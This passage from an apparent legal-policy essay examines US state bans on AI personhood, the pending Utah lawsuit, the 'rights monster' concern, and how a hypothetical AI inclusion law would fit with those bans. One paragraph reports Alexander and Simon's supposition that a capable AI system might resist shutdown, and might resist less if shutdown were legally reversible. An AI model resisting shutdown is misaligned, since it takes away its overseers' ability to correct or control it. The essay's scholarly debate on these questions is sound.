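### Bans without a review date

Tony Rost argues in The Regulatory Review that none of these laws contains a way to correct it if it turns out to be wrong. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, and he cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some inner experience within a decade. On those figures, the legislatures are probably right for now, but Rost objects that an incorrect ban would have the same text as a correct one.

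He proposes two remedies. A sunset clause would end the ban after, say, ten years unless the legislature renewed it. A review trigger would send the law back to the legislature if a body such as the National Academies reported a material change in the science. Nobody can prevent a sunset by failing to write a report, but ten years is a very long time in AI, and an accidental lapse would leave the question to the courts. With a trigger, the ban stays in force during the review, which might appeal more to sponsors who worry about judges. Neither remedy would appeal to Claggett, whose reasons don't depend on scientific evidence.

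Rost also worries that officials will treat the scientific question as closed. He compares the bans with the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred a federal health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 per cent. The comparison is suggestive at best because, as Rost acknowledges, the state bills have nothing to do with research funding.

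He overstates the point when he says the laws close the question permanently. A legislature can ordinarily repeal its own statutes, and Utah's could presumably repeal its ban in the same bill that created an AI status. Someone would still have to raise the subject, and a majority would have to vote for the repeal.

### The lawsuit in Utah

In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law in court. It argued that the law is vague and violates the separation of powers, because it forbids courts and present and future legislatures to recognise rights in anything nonhuman. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the group lacked standing, the issue was political and the law was constitutional. The group answered that it was not asking the court to decide whether animals have rights. The case was still pending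 in June 2026.

Victory would restore Utah judges' power to consider AI personhood, but judges elsewhere have been reluctant to use that power for animals. In a case about elephants, Colorado's Supreme Court said that the right to challenge detention comes from "the status of being a person", not from passing a test of autonomy. Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren't Persons* quotes the court's remark that no American court had recognised a nonhuman species as a legal person. The bans therefore mostly forbid something courts were unlikely to do. Liebman objects that judges keep telling advocates to take their case to legislatures, and thinks laws like Utah's are a reason for judges to stop doing so.

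### The "rights monster" and the off-switch

Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI personhood for reasons well beyond their doubts about machine consciousness. They think almost any right granted to AI would lead to more, because rights give their holders freedom from control and AI systems, unlike companies, can argue for themselves. In his own summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) adds that AI systems are easy to copy, so if they could vote they would soon outnumber human voters.

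Their most practical worry is that AI could gain legal powers by running companies, which bans on personhood may not prevent. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone. Companies can own property and spend money on elections, so the agent would in effect acquire those powers. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has outlined a similar idea for "non-human corporations". Some lawyers think existing law may already allow this. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes Shawn Bayern's argument that people could put an algorithm in charge of a limited liability company, and that it could then set up companies for other algorithms. The Ohio and Missouri bills would close this route by barring AI from serving as a director or manager, but AI Frontiers notes that the enacted bans leave it open.

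Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems, that governments register the systems, and that courts be able to read the reasons for the systems' decisions. They also want developers to build "qualiaphobic" AI, which *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (Hoel 2026) describes as AI whose architecture no present or future theory could count as conscious. An AI status law would not need to cover such a system. But nobody can check a design against theories that do not yet exist, so a tribunal should treat the label "qualiaphobic" as cautiously as the label "aligned".

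Alexander and Simon argue that giving AI systems rights would not mean losing control of them. Governments already quarantine people and commit them to hospital, subject to fair procedures. Suspending an AI system would restrict its liberty, they say, but would not violate a right to continued existence if the company preserved the system's weights and state and an independent body regularly reviewed the decision. They add that a capable system might resist shutdown less if the law guaranteed that shutdown was reversible. Corporate personhood raises no problem of control, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. But they regard natural personhood as a fact that the state recognises and cannot abolish by withdrawing recognition. On that view, if Ohio banned AI personhood, an AI system that really was a person would still be one, but without legal protection.

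The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Neither thinks current systems qualify as persons, and Alexander and Simon do not advocate building any that would. Their argument answers the fear that nobody could switch off an AI with rights, but only if dangerous systems are caught in time. It does little to address concerns about AIs gaining votes or wealth. Hoel and Aguirre's slippery-slope argument applies much more strongly to those powers than to a duty not to cause pain-like states. Animal cruelty laws have existed for a long time without leading to votes for animals, although animals cannot campaign for the vote.

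Alexander also co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, which calls the state bans premature, so the two works are not independent support for the same position.

### When an inclusion law meets a ban

If one state enacted the invented statute and its neighbour had a ban, the result would depend on the kind of ban. A law like Tennessee's would probably leave room for duties on developers, since cruelty laws protect animals without making them persons. It is less clear that Utah's would. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2024) says Utah's law defines personhood as having any legal rights or duties, which would prevent a system from bringing its own claim. A duty that a developer owed to the state and a public inspector enforced might still be lawful. Ohio's bill would block even that duty if it depended on sentience, because the bill would declare every AI system non-sentient.

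An inclusion law should therefore place duties on people, let an official or a human guardian bring the claim, and define each capacity by its function. Within a single state, these measures would not overcome a ban that expressly covered the new protections, just as evidence about pain could not help the laboratory rats that Congress excluded. The legislature would have to repeal or amend the ban in the same act. A federal inclusion law would override conflicting state bans.

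The most likely problem between states is relocation. System B's developer could move the servers to Utah and keep selling the product in the state that protects the system. The inclusion law should therefore apply to any company that offers a system to users in the state, wherever its servers are. If the company withdrew from the state entirely, local officials would have much less power over it, and Utah's courts might refuse to apply a status that Utah law rejects. The statute could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to deposit a preserved copy in the state before the system goes on sale. The tribunal could then reach that copy, but the requirement would not protect the copies running in Utah.
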